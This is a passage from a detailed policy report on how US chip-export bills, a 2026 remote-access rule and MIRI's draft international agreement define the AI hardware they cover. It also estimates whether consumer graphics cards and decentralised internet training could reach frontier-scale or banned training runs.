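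The law's requirements apply to a "covered integrated circuit product", but its exclusions refer to a "covered integrated circuit", a term the text never defines. This mismatch hardly matters for gaming cards, because other clauses also exempt them, but it might matter for server CPUs, which companies market for data centres.

The June version also moved further away from an off-switch. The 2025 version would have required the Commerce Department to study ways to check what work a chip is doing, and ways to change how a chip functions if somebody acquired it illegally. The U.S. House of Representatives amendment omits both studies and states that nothing in it directs the department to require a "kill switch" or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation. The amendment doesn't ban off-switches or limit the department's other powers, but the authority to require them would have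 to come from elsewhere.

A company could satisfy the June version without a tracking device in the chip, through either periodic inspections of the data centre or regular statements from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. The Commerce Department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it, which would amount to a registry of part of the world's accelerators.

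Both bills were close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to approve. Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed very little and that Congress could release the combined text within days. Its definitions may therefore differ slightly from those of April and June.

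Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports both bills, has described the tracking bill as broader than it is. Before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at a hearing of Scott's committee, she said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but under the June wording an RTX 5090 could leave without a tag.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot import accelerators can rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) largely reversed this position for AI chips.

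A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the TPP of all the chips added together) to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 17 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. So the rule still lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power to run models for a great many customers, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

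The capacity counts whether it is in one data centre or spread across several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if they form a network that works as a single system, sharing resources, balancing work between sites and copying data. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators would apparently stay under the threshold at both. If the operators joined their sites for a single training run, their combined capacity would probably exceed it.

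The hardware definition again covers 3A090 and 4A090, along with related codes for products that also do encryption, but it excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately. This is BIS's own definition, which, unlike the one in the two bills, includes the fastest gaming cards. About 1,790 RTX 5090s in a foreign data centre would reach the threshold. The RTX 4090 D and 5090 D are not covered, so a data centre using only those cards would appear to fall outside the rule, however many it had.

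Two features of the rule would be useful to anyone designing an off-switch. First, it can apply to chips that are already in place. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that starts renting to Chinese companies on this scale needs permission even if it bought its chips years earlier for something else. Second, unlike most earlier computing thresholds, the rule treats training and inference alike. BIS justifies it by the danger that hostile countries could train or run advanced models, and exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

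The rule's legal basis is uncertain, however. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had been asking Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company that lost business because of the rule could argue in court that BIS did need such a law.

### Chips that never leave the United States

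American export law is a poor basis for a general off-switch because it applies only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad. This limit is explicit in the U.S. House of Representatives amendment, which does not direct the Commerce Department to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States. The AI Overwatch Act concerns only a few countries and their companies. It restricts sales to them and has provisions against Chinese AI firms' remote use of advanced chips, but Eastland describes those provisions as covering data centres overseas.

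The November rule has the same limit. It restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. If a data centre in Texas bought its chips from an American seller, there was no export to license, and the rule doesn't appear to stop that data centre from renting them to a Chinese company.

This makes sense for laws meant to keep American chips from rival countries, but it leaves a serious gap for a Halt. The leading American AI companies do much of their training in the United States, and President Biden's order on reporting large clusters is no longer in force.

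The tracking bill would also miss many chips abroad. Its requirements apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it in a foreign country, and the Commerce Department would have up to a year to write the final rule. An accelerator that reached a foreign data centre before then and stays there with the same owner would need no location check. Nvidia may fill some of this gap. Eastland reported that the company will require foreign customers that rent out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits. This requirement also applies only outside the United States.

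An American company can therefore buy ten thousand H100s from an American supplier, install them in one building in Ohio and start a training run without having to tell the government under the November rule or either bill. The rule and the bills also would not apply to someone in the United States who bought twenty RTX 5090s.

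## Which chips do proposed international agreements cover?

The international agreements that researchers have proposed would apply to chips inside the United States as well as to exports. They would either register certain types of chip, wherever they are, or limit how much computing power anyone can gather without monitoring. The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 takes the second approach, and almost any modern chip counts towards its limit. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s in one room would exceed the limit, and on one reading three expensive Apple desktops would too.

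### Registering AI chips by type

Sastry and colleagues discussed a registry of AI chips in 2024, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how one might work. Manufacturers would give each high-performance AI chip a cryptographic identifier, either built into the hardware or tied to its firmware. A central database would record each chip's owner, location, declared use and every transfer. Manufacturers would also report how many chips they produce and who buys them, and customs officers could seize undeclared chips.

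The main advantage of listing chips by type is that registration starts at the factory. A manufacturer knows which chips it is making, even if it doesn't know who will connect them or to what. A registry would therefore include even chips that someone buys one at a time from different sellers.

There is also a good case for listing only AI chips. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware, a legal limit on AI computing would burden only a few large firms and affect only fairly large clusters. He adds that AI chips can carry security features like those in modern phones, which use a secret key inside the chip to refuse unapproved software.

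The supply chain also makes accelerators easier to count. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in frontier accelerators. Inspectors at the few factories that do this packaging or make HBM could count most new accelerators. They would see no current gaming cards, which don't use HBM, and very few CPUs, which rarely do. A registry of accelerators would therefore be fairly easy to compile, but extending it to gaming cards would require counting them somewhere else.

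Al Ramiah and colleagues would include GPUs, TPUs and other specialised chips "above a compute threshold", but they don't set the threshold. They suggest that a group of technical agencies, trade bodies and chip-producing countries could agree on one, perhaps using MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests for AI hardware. The registry would include the RTX 5090 if it started at the US export limit of 4,800 TPP, but not if it started at the performance of one H100. Any threshold also gives manufacturers a reason to design chips just below it, as Nvidia did with the RTX 5090 D.

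### MIRI's covered chip clusters

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, puts its main limit on groups of chips. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more than the speed or the memory of 16 H100s. That means a combined TPP above 253,184, or more than 1,280 GB of what the drafters call "accelerator memory". Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

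- they are in the same place,
- the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and therefore exempt. A third server in the same building would bring all 24 chips under the agreement.

The agreement would define AI chips broadly. The definition covers chips designed primarily for AI, among which the drafters include GPUs, TPUs and NPUs (small AI processors now common in laptops and phones). It "may also include" hardware designed for other purposes that people can effectively repurpose for AI. The drafters would leave a more precise definition to an annex. They accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and give this as their reason for relying on a cluster's total capacity. The agreement would require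 monitoring of any cluster whose chips could train or run AI models and together exceed the capacity limit.

Under this approach, a buyer gains nothing by substituting a slightly slower chip, because every chip counts in proportion to its speed and memory. MIRI's draft would count the RTX 5090 D as 0.3 H100s, and 41 of them would exceed the memory limit. Someone with one powerful card at home would have nothing to declare.

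Under MIRI's draft, each country would have to put its covered chip clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. Monitoring could include a way to disable the chips remotely, and operators would have to power them down if inspectors could not rule out prohibited uses. The covered chip cluster is therefore the closest thing in the draft to a list of the hardware an off-switch would need to cover.

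### Two other lists in the same draft

The draft also relies on types of chip, which makes its broad definition a problem. Article VI would require authorities to track every new AI chip from the factory until somebody installs it in a declared cluster. If GPUs count as AI chips, this would cover every new RTX 5090, and there would seem to be no lawful way for one to reach a gamer's PC.

This is presumably unintended, since another article lets people keep small numbers of AI chips without monitoring. The notes on Article VI also describe current AI chips as recognisable by their large amounts of HBM, which the RTX 5090 lacks. A narrower definition in the annex could solve the problem without weakening the limit on clusters. Forty gaming cards in a room would still be a networked cluster, because the part of the definition that covers clusters refers to "chips", not "AI chips".

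A much longer list applies to trade with countries outside the agreement. Members would need approval to sell those countries any "advanced" chip, meaning one made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, even if it has nothing to do with AI. Factories have used such processes since about 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in practically all recent computers and phones. Members could trade non-AI chips freely with one another. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's has export controls on non-AI chips.

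### Why 16 H100s?

The drafters chose the figure of 16 H100s partly because of how long illegal training would take. They assume that a cluster runs at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the point at which the agreement would require approval and monitoring of a training run. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which the agreement would ban training.

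The drafters also chose this limit because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. They thought an even lower limit would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find, but they acknowledge that the limit might still have to drop to eight. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower it immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

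The figure of 25 Gbit/s was chosen because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to split a training run among several small clusters. The usual methods for training over slow connections keep a full copy of the model at each site, so the memory at a site limits the size of the model. Standard training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 GB is enough for a model with about 80 billion parameters.

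The argument about time works for training a model from scratch but is weaker for modifying an existing one. The draft would ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to post-train an older model. On the drafters' assumptions, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would reach that threshold in 73 days. They say that countries can't feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but can prevent large modifications to them. The limit on clusters would not be enough by itself to prevent those modifications.

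The cost argument is weaker for gaming cards. At the launch price, 38 RTX 5090s cost about $76,000, less than a sixth of the drafters' figure for 16 H100s. Most hobbyists would still never spend that much, but many small businesses could.

### Chips below the limit

MIRI's draft would not require anyone to register "loose" chips, meaning those outside a covered cluster. Governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice new clusters being assembled. The drafters considered and rejected a full registry. They expect few loose H100-class chips to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters, and they hope whistleblowers will report new clusters.

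This is plausible for H100s, which people rarely keep outside data centres, but much less so for gaming cards, nearly all of which are outside them. The sale of one RTX 5090 would fall below the threshold of one H100-equivalent for government monitoring. Three add up to about 1.3 H100-equivalents, but the drafters' notes don't make clear whether the threshold applies to each chip or to the whole purchase. Somebody who bought the cards one at a time would break the rules with the thirty-eighth, and quite possibly no official would have a record of any of them.

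Even known small clusters might stay outside the system for a while. Article V gives countries 120 days to find all their covered clusters and move them to declared facilities, but the plan in the draft's appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. Any cluster of gaming cards that a private person is likely to own would fall in this range.

### Four test cases

The table shows how the definition applies to four collections of hardware without data-centre accelerators. The desktops are Mac Studios in one office. The supercomputer is Japan's Fugaku, which runs entirely on about 159,000 CPUs. The home computers each have an RTX 3060 gaming card with 12 GB of memory.

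| Hardware | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory | Covered on paper? | Unclear wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 RTX 5090s in one room | 16.9 | 1,280 GB | yes, by speed | whether unconnected cards should count |
| 3 desktops with 512 GB of shared memory each | 0.2 | 1,536 GB | only if shared memory counts | "accelerator memory" |
| A supercomputer built only from CPUs | about 2,170 | about 5 million GB | yes | whether ordinary CPU servers count too |
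| 1,000 home computers working together | about 50 | 12,000 GB | yes | "networked to perform workloads together" |

Forty RTX 5090s would exceed the speed limit, and their memory would be exactly at the memory limit, which one more card would exceed. Cards in the same place count as a cluster even if they aren't connected, so a shop with 38 boxed RTX 5090s would have a covered cluster. So would an internet café with 107 RTX 3060s, which have only about five H100-equivalents of speed but exceed the memory limit with 1,284 GB. Some businesses would therefore cross a limit without ever having run an AI model, though the drafters are right that nobody would do so by keeping a few old games consoles.

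In a Mac Studio, the CPU and the graphics processor share one pool of memory. The draft doesn't define "accelerator memory", so it is unclear whether this pool counts. There is a good technical reason to include it, since the graphics processor can use most of it to run a large model. But then 41 ordinary laptops with 32 GB each would also be a covered cluster, and many offices have more laptops than that on one floor.

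The drafters could avoid this by counting only memory above a certain bandwidth, since the Mac's memory is about six times faster than a typical thin laptop's. They may not always have meant to include memory. Article II sets the memory limit, but Article V mentions only "capacity" when it repeats the definition, and the appendix mentions only computing capacity.

Fugaku, a supercomputer built from CPUs, exceeds the speed limit more than a hundredfold, and the drafters list "every supercomputer" among their examples of covered clusters. But the limit could also cover ordinary servers that a company might use only for its website and payroll. Thirty-eight of Intel's fastest Xeon CPUs, which fit into 19 two-processor servers, exceed it if their theoretical maximum speed counts.

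The draft doesn't define "effective" computing capacity. The word could mean that CPUs count for less than their theoretical maximum, but the draft's only method of calculation is to add up each chip's TPP. The draft notes that military and intelligence data centres may exceed the limit while doing work unrelated to AI. It proposes less intrusive inspections for sensitive sites, but nothing similar for a company's payroll servers.

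A thousand home computers working on one job are "networked to perform workloads together", even though they are far apart and have slow connections, because this condition sets no minimum bandwidth. A thousand older office computers without graphics cards would together have only 4 to 10 H100-equivalents and would be below the speed limit.

The bandwidth condition might also apply, depending on whether the 25 Gbit/s refers to the connections of a single machine or to all the connections in the network. The drafters' notes suggest a single machine, in which case home broadband is too slow. If the figure covers the whole network, 26 homes with gigabit broadband would exceed it.

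The rule about working together is a sensible way to stop decentralised AI training, but it would also cover Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. The usual monitoring would not work for such a network, because covered clusters have to be in declared facilities and the volunteers' computers are in their homes. In practice the network would have to close unless the technical body found a way to exempt it.

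### How the proposed limits compare

*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, also sets limits on computing power. The table gives its figures and Aguirre's, as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. For comparison, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed banned above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
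|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training older models) | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB of memory |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none set | none set | none set | none set |

MIRI's limits are by far the strictest. Its ban on training starts at a thousandth of the computation that Aguirre or Miotti and colleagues would allow. Its hardware limit is about a sixth of the 101 H100s at which Miotti and colleagues would require a licence. Measured in gaming cards, MIRI's limit is equivalent to 38 RTX 5090s, compared with about 240 for the licence threshold.

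Aguirre proposes capping both how much computing goes into training an AI system and how fast the trained system can run. His speed limits are not directly comparable with the other proposals' limits, because a company could own a very large data centre and still comply, provided that no single AI system there ran too fast. He also warns that as chips get faster, a fixed limit on computing will cover smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually single GPUs.

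Koopmanschap and Barten credit Al Ramiah and colleagues with proposing a ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so this may be what the team had in mind. But the earlier paper mentions 10²⁵ FLOP, along with a cluster speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, only as an example of figures that regulatory proposals often use. It suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold, using tests of what models can do.

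### The eight-GPU limit

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose monitoring any collection of more than eight top GPUs from 2024. They argue that the limit should start low because nobody knows how much computing power is safe.

How strict the book's limit is depends on which GPUs it covers and how they are counted. In the book's online supplement, the limit is eight H100s, half of MIRI's. But Nvidia also announced the B200 in 2024, and eight of those equal about 18 H100s, slightly more than MIRI would allow. If the rule applied only to GPUs as powerful as an H100, people could own any number of RTX 5090s, but if it applied to computing power equivalent to eight H100s, 19 RTX 5090s would exceed the limit.

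On the assumptions that MIRI's drafters use, eight H100s would need four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and forty years to perform 10²⁵, so one objection to the limit is that eight GPUs are far too few to train a dangerous model. The usual reply is that better algorithms keep reducing the amount of computation that a given ability requires. The drafters make a similar argument for their training limits, adding that setting a limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. This is a good reason for a low limit, but it would support a limit of four GPUs equally well, and at some point a limit becomes too low to enforce.

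Others object that governments should not count the computer parts in people's homes. According to the supplement, ordinary people would not notice the rule because they could never afford nine H100s. The critic who raised gaming cards in the online discussion had a fair point, since enough RTX 5090s to match nine H100s cost about a seventh as much at launch. Still, very few gamers own more than two such cards, and two have less computing power than one H100. The rule would mainly affect small businesses, university laboratories and a few wealthy enthusiasts.

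That changes if the limit also covers memory, as MIRI's does. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. An internet café with 54 RTX 3060s would exceed this, and one person could exceed it with two Mac Studios if shared memory counts.

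## Could consumer graphics cards train a frontier model?

A million RTX 5090s have enough arithmetic speed to train a 2025 frontier model in about 100 days. The largest published training run on consumer cards seems to be one that ended in June 2026, and it used about 1/16,000 as much computation. A run at the size where MIRI's draft agreement would start to ban training is much more plausible, because it needs only about 2,000 cards.

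### Counting the cards

The number of cards needed is the total FLOP for training divided by the FLOP one card can perform in the time available. An RTX 5090 can perform up to about 2×10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers with the 32-bit running totals usual in training. If it achieves 30 per cent of this peak (its utilisation) for 100 days, it performs about 5.2×10²⁰ FLOP.

That utilisation may be too high for cards connected over the internet. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, measured 24 per cent across a whole run of this kind and about 20 per cent in the parts open to outside contributors, so the table gives both 30 and 20 per cent. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

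| Training run | FLOP | RTX 5090s at 30% | RTX 5090s at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed ban starts here | 10²⁴ | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4×10²⁴ | 7,700 | 11,600 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 19,000 | 29,000 |
| Roughly the scale of xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10²⁶ | 960,000 | 1.4 million |

Several other assumptions would each change these numbers by about a factor of two or less. RTX 4090s are slower, at about 1.65×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a run would need about a fifth more of them. Training with 8-bit numbers, as some developers do, would roughly halve the number of cards, and so would letting the run take 200 days. Using ordinary gaming cards would make a bigger difference, since it takes about eight RTX 3060s to match one RTX 5090.

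The computation used in frontier training has also grown about fivefold a year recently, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A frontier run in late 2026 might therefore need several million RTX 5090s, about as many cards of that class as exist.

For the 10²⁴ run, 1,900 cards would cost about $3.9 million at the launch price. The H100s needed to do the same work, about 390 of them, would cost $13 million. If only raw computing speed mattered, gaming cards would be the cheaper way to break a ban on training.

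### Fitting the model into small memories

Training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so one RTX 5090, with 32 GB, can train a model of about 2 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters. Training one copy of it would fill the memory of about 335 RTX 5090s.

Many internet training methods make this worse because every site has to hold the whole model. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a method that avoids this for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Each card trains some of the sub-networks, and no card holds them all. The method trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate L40S cards, which are data-centre cards with 48 GB of memory each. This is a modest test because a model of that size would nearly fit on a gaming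 card, but the paper also reports a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch.

Pipeline parallelism works for ordinary models too. It divides the model's layers into stages, and each card holds one stage, does that part of the calculation and passes the result to a card holding the next stage. Memory per card then no longer limits the size of the model, but the cards have to send each other data constantly.

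### Training over slow links

In normal training, each chip or group of chips holding a copy of the model works on different text, and after each step they all combine their adjustments to the parameters. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 this way over home broadband would take roughly 5,000 years. Training took about 235,000 steps, and after each one, sending and receiving 671 billion 32-bit numbers would take about eight days at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s).

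DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is the best-known way to reduce this traffic. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved from the starting point, and average those changes.
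4. They all apply the average, which gives them the same model again, and repeat the process.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites need 500 times less bandwidth, and the DiLoCo paper found only a small loss of quality. Sites can reduce the bandwidth they need further by sending fewer bits per number, sending only the largest changes, or continuing to train during the exchange. A site usually records the changes it leaves out and adds them to later messages.

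These savings make the model worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging does not fully correct this. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the trade-off on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight participants and links of 100 Mbit/s. When the participants exchanged changes every 100 steps, their chips spent only 36 per cent of the time computing. Exchanging every 500 steps raised this to 74 per cent, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 22.7. DiLoCo's inventors reported a smaller loss, so the effect on quality evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

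Adding participants also increases drift. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computation by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result, and a million sites about 15 times as much. Nobody has tested the method near this scale, and the pattern may not hold. If it did, the million cards in the table would be far too few.

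Pipeline parallelism creates a different kind of traffic, because each stage must pass its results to the next. In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, each batch of text would have produced 671 megabits of data at every boundary between stages, enough to occupy a 200 Mbit/s link for more than three seconds. They designed the model so that this data could always be compressed about a hundredfold. Larger models also reduce the share of time that cards spend waiting, because computation grows with the square of the layers' width, while the data passed between stages grows only in proportion to the width.

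### Failures and power

Large training runs break down often, even in data centres. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's run for its Llama 3 405B model, in which 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a million cards would have a failure every three minutes, not counting interruptions from owners turning off their computers or using their cards for games. Ordinary training software stops when one participant disappears, so a volunteer run needs software that can continue without the missing machine and bring new ones up to date.

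Universities and other institutions could also contribute cards, but *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points out that their machines are behind firewalls and run incompatible software that no single operator controls.

Electricity limits a large run more than a small one. The 1,900 cards for a 10²⁴ run would draw about 1.1 megawatts, four times as much as the equivalent H100s. Running them for 100 days would use about $400,000 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than the price of the cards. A million cards would draw 575 megawatts, not counting the computers around them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives 350 megawatts for xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. The grid could probably supply the cards if they were spread across a million homes, but the households would have to pay for the electricity or be reimbursed.

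### What hardware have decentralised runs used?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, distinguishes between large companies that spread a training run over several of their own sites and communities that train models over the internet. In both cases, most of the impressive results come from data-centre hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a corporate example, a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions with a variant of DiLoCo. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, far more than most homes have.

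The table compares three training runs conducted over the internet with published hardware details. The FLOP figure for Covenant-72B is an estimate based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Finished | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10²² | up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5×10²³ | about 160 B200s at most |
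| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3×10²² | about 105 gaming, workstation and small data-centre cards |

The start-up Prime Intellect organised the INTELLECT-1 training run using DiLoCo. The run used 112 H100s in 14 servers, so it was decentralised only in that the servers were far apart.

Covenant-72B also used data-centre hardware, although anyone could join the training run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s. The blockchain network Bittensor paid participants, at least 70 of whom contributed at some point, with up to 20 participants' contributions counted in each round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed changes to the model, 146 times smaller than the originals. This kept the chips busy about 94.5 per cent of the time, on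 links no faster than 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up.

The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly more than the 65.6 per cent of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. This is strong evidence that slow links no longer prevent training at this scale, but weak evidence that gaming cards could do the same, because training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1,150 GB of memory. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB, while eight RTX 5090s have 256 GB. Each participant's eight B200s would also have exceeded MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents on their own.

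Claims about the largest decentralised training run often count only parameters. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims the record for a 107-billion-parameter model that it says it trained with China Mobile in July 2025. But the amount of computation also depends on the number of training tokens, and a large model can still perform poorly. Nous Research's Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens over the company's Psyche network, scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU in the comparison by Lidin and colleagues, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as a test of whether decentralised training works, with model quality as the next goal.

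BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) described plans for a trillion-parameter successor to Covenant-72B. By the same rule, training one copy would need 16,000 GB of memory, about as much as eleven servers with eight B200s each. The organisers would have to split the model between participants or find participants with much bigger machines.

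### The Pluralis run on consumer cards

Volunteers had trained smaller models on consumer hardware before Pluralis-8B. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a volunteer run that took 22 days and would have taken eight older data-centre GPUs more than three months. Pluralis-8B is a much more serious test. The company Pluralis Research ran it for 40 days in May and June 2026 and excluded the more powerful data-centre GPUs. It divided the model into seven stages, and contributors with at least 24 GB of graphics memory could hold one of the five middle stages.

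Avraham and colleagues report that the run had 330 contributor nodes in total, but Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion piece, describes the run as using "thousands" of GPUs, which is far too high.

Training was robust to unreliable participants. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and when many left at once, the model recovered within a few thousand steps. For each unit of peak speed, the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster. The model's training error was slightly higher than that of a centralised comparison run, but that run used the same compression methods, so the comparison does not measure how much the compression reduced quality.

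Many of the contributors' machines were probably servers, perhaps rented ones, rather than gaming PCs. Half of all the machines had more than about 500 GB of system memory, and none had less than 80 GB, whereas a gaming PC typically has 16 to 64 GB. Two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090, made up 55 per cent of the contributor nodes, and the rest were workstation cards and L40S data-centre cards. By late June the gaming cards' share of active contributors had fallen to about 40 per cent.

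Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. It ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which accounted for 30 per cent of the total peak speed. It had four more machines in each middle stage. If those were as fast as its others, the company provided more than half the total.

Adding cards to such a run can increase the risk of drift, because it adds copies of each stage. Pluralis had roughly 8 to 16 copies of each stage and, because of this risk, declined to add more to the last stage, although that stage was the slowest. A million RTX 5090s training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would have about 3,000 copies of each stage. The 10²⁴ run looks far easier in this respect. Standard scaling rules suggest a model of about 90 billion parameters for that much computation, and 1,900 cards would hold only about 40 copies of it.

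Cheaper runs may already be happening. An October 2026 press release, BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter*, reported that a team called Chutes had spent $6,500 training an 8-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090s. If the cards rent for 50 cents an hour, $6,500 buys about 3×10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the computation used to train Pluralis-8B. The claim is plausible at that price, but it gives little indication of how good the model is.

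### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

Since late 2023, technology news sites have reported that workshops in China rebuild RTX 4090s for servers, moving the processor and memory to new circuit boards with slimmer coolers so that several cards fit side by side. Some versions have 48 GB of memory instead of 24 GB. There seems to be no reliable public count of these cards, and their existence doesn't show that anyone has trained a large model with them, since running existing models is an equally good reason to buy one.

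For training, though, a building full of rebuilt cards would be much more useful than the same number of cards in homes. Doubling the memory halves the number of cards each copy of the model needs. More importantly, the owner can connect the servers with data-centre networking, which is hundreds of times faster than home broadband. The cards would still be less efficient than H100s because they lack NVLink, but they would not depend on DiLoCo or on home users leaving their computers on. Anyone who trained a model at 10²⁴ FLOP on gaming cards would probably do it this way.

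### Reinforcement learning suits weaker machines

The runs described so far were pre-training. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and is now a standard way to improve a model's reasoning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the machines only have to run the model and send back the text it generates.

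That work depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, so an RTX 5090 compares much better with an H100 here than in pre-training. A 32-billion-parameter model also needs far less memory, about 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter compared with about 512 GB in training.

The machines do need updated parameters from time to time. Sending all 32 billion at 16 bits each takes about 12 minutes on a 700 Mbit/s connection. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines keep generating with an older model, typically two to five updates old, while the new one arrives.

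Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and the machines generating answers used four times as much computing power as those doing the training. While the run was under way, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 409* (2025) that its success would change how many groups could compete to build advanced AI. But for its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster.

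Other forms of further training are also getting easier on consumer cards. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports a method for adapting open-weight models over ordinary internet links. In the paper's tests, the method was up to 40 times faster than sending uncompressed data, with no loss of quality.

Post-training matters for the hardware list because it starts with a model that someone else has already trained. On the assumptions behind the first table, 190 RTX 5090s would take 100 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training older models. Reinforcement learning would probably take more cards, because generating text leaves much of a card's arithmetic speed unused. A determined small company could still buy enough.

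### How far could decentralised training grow?

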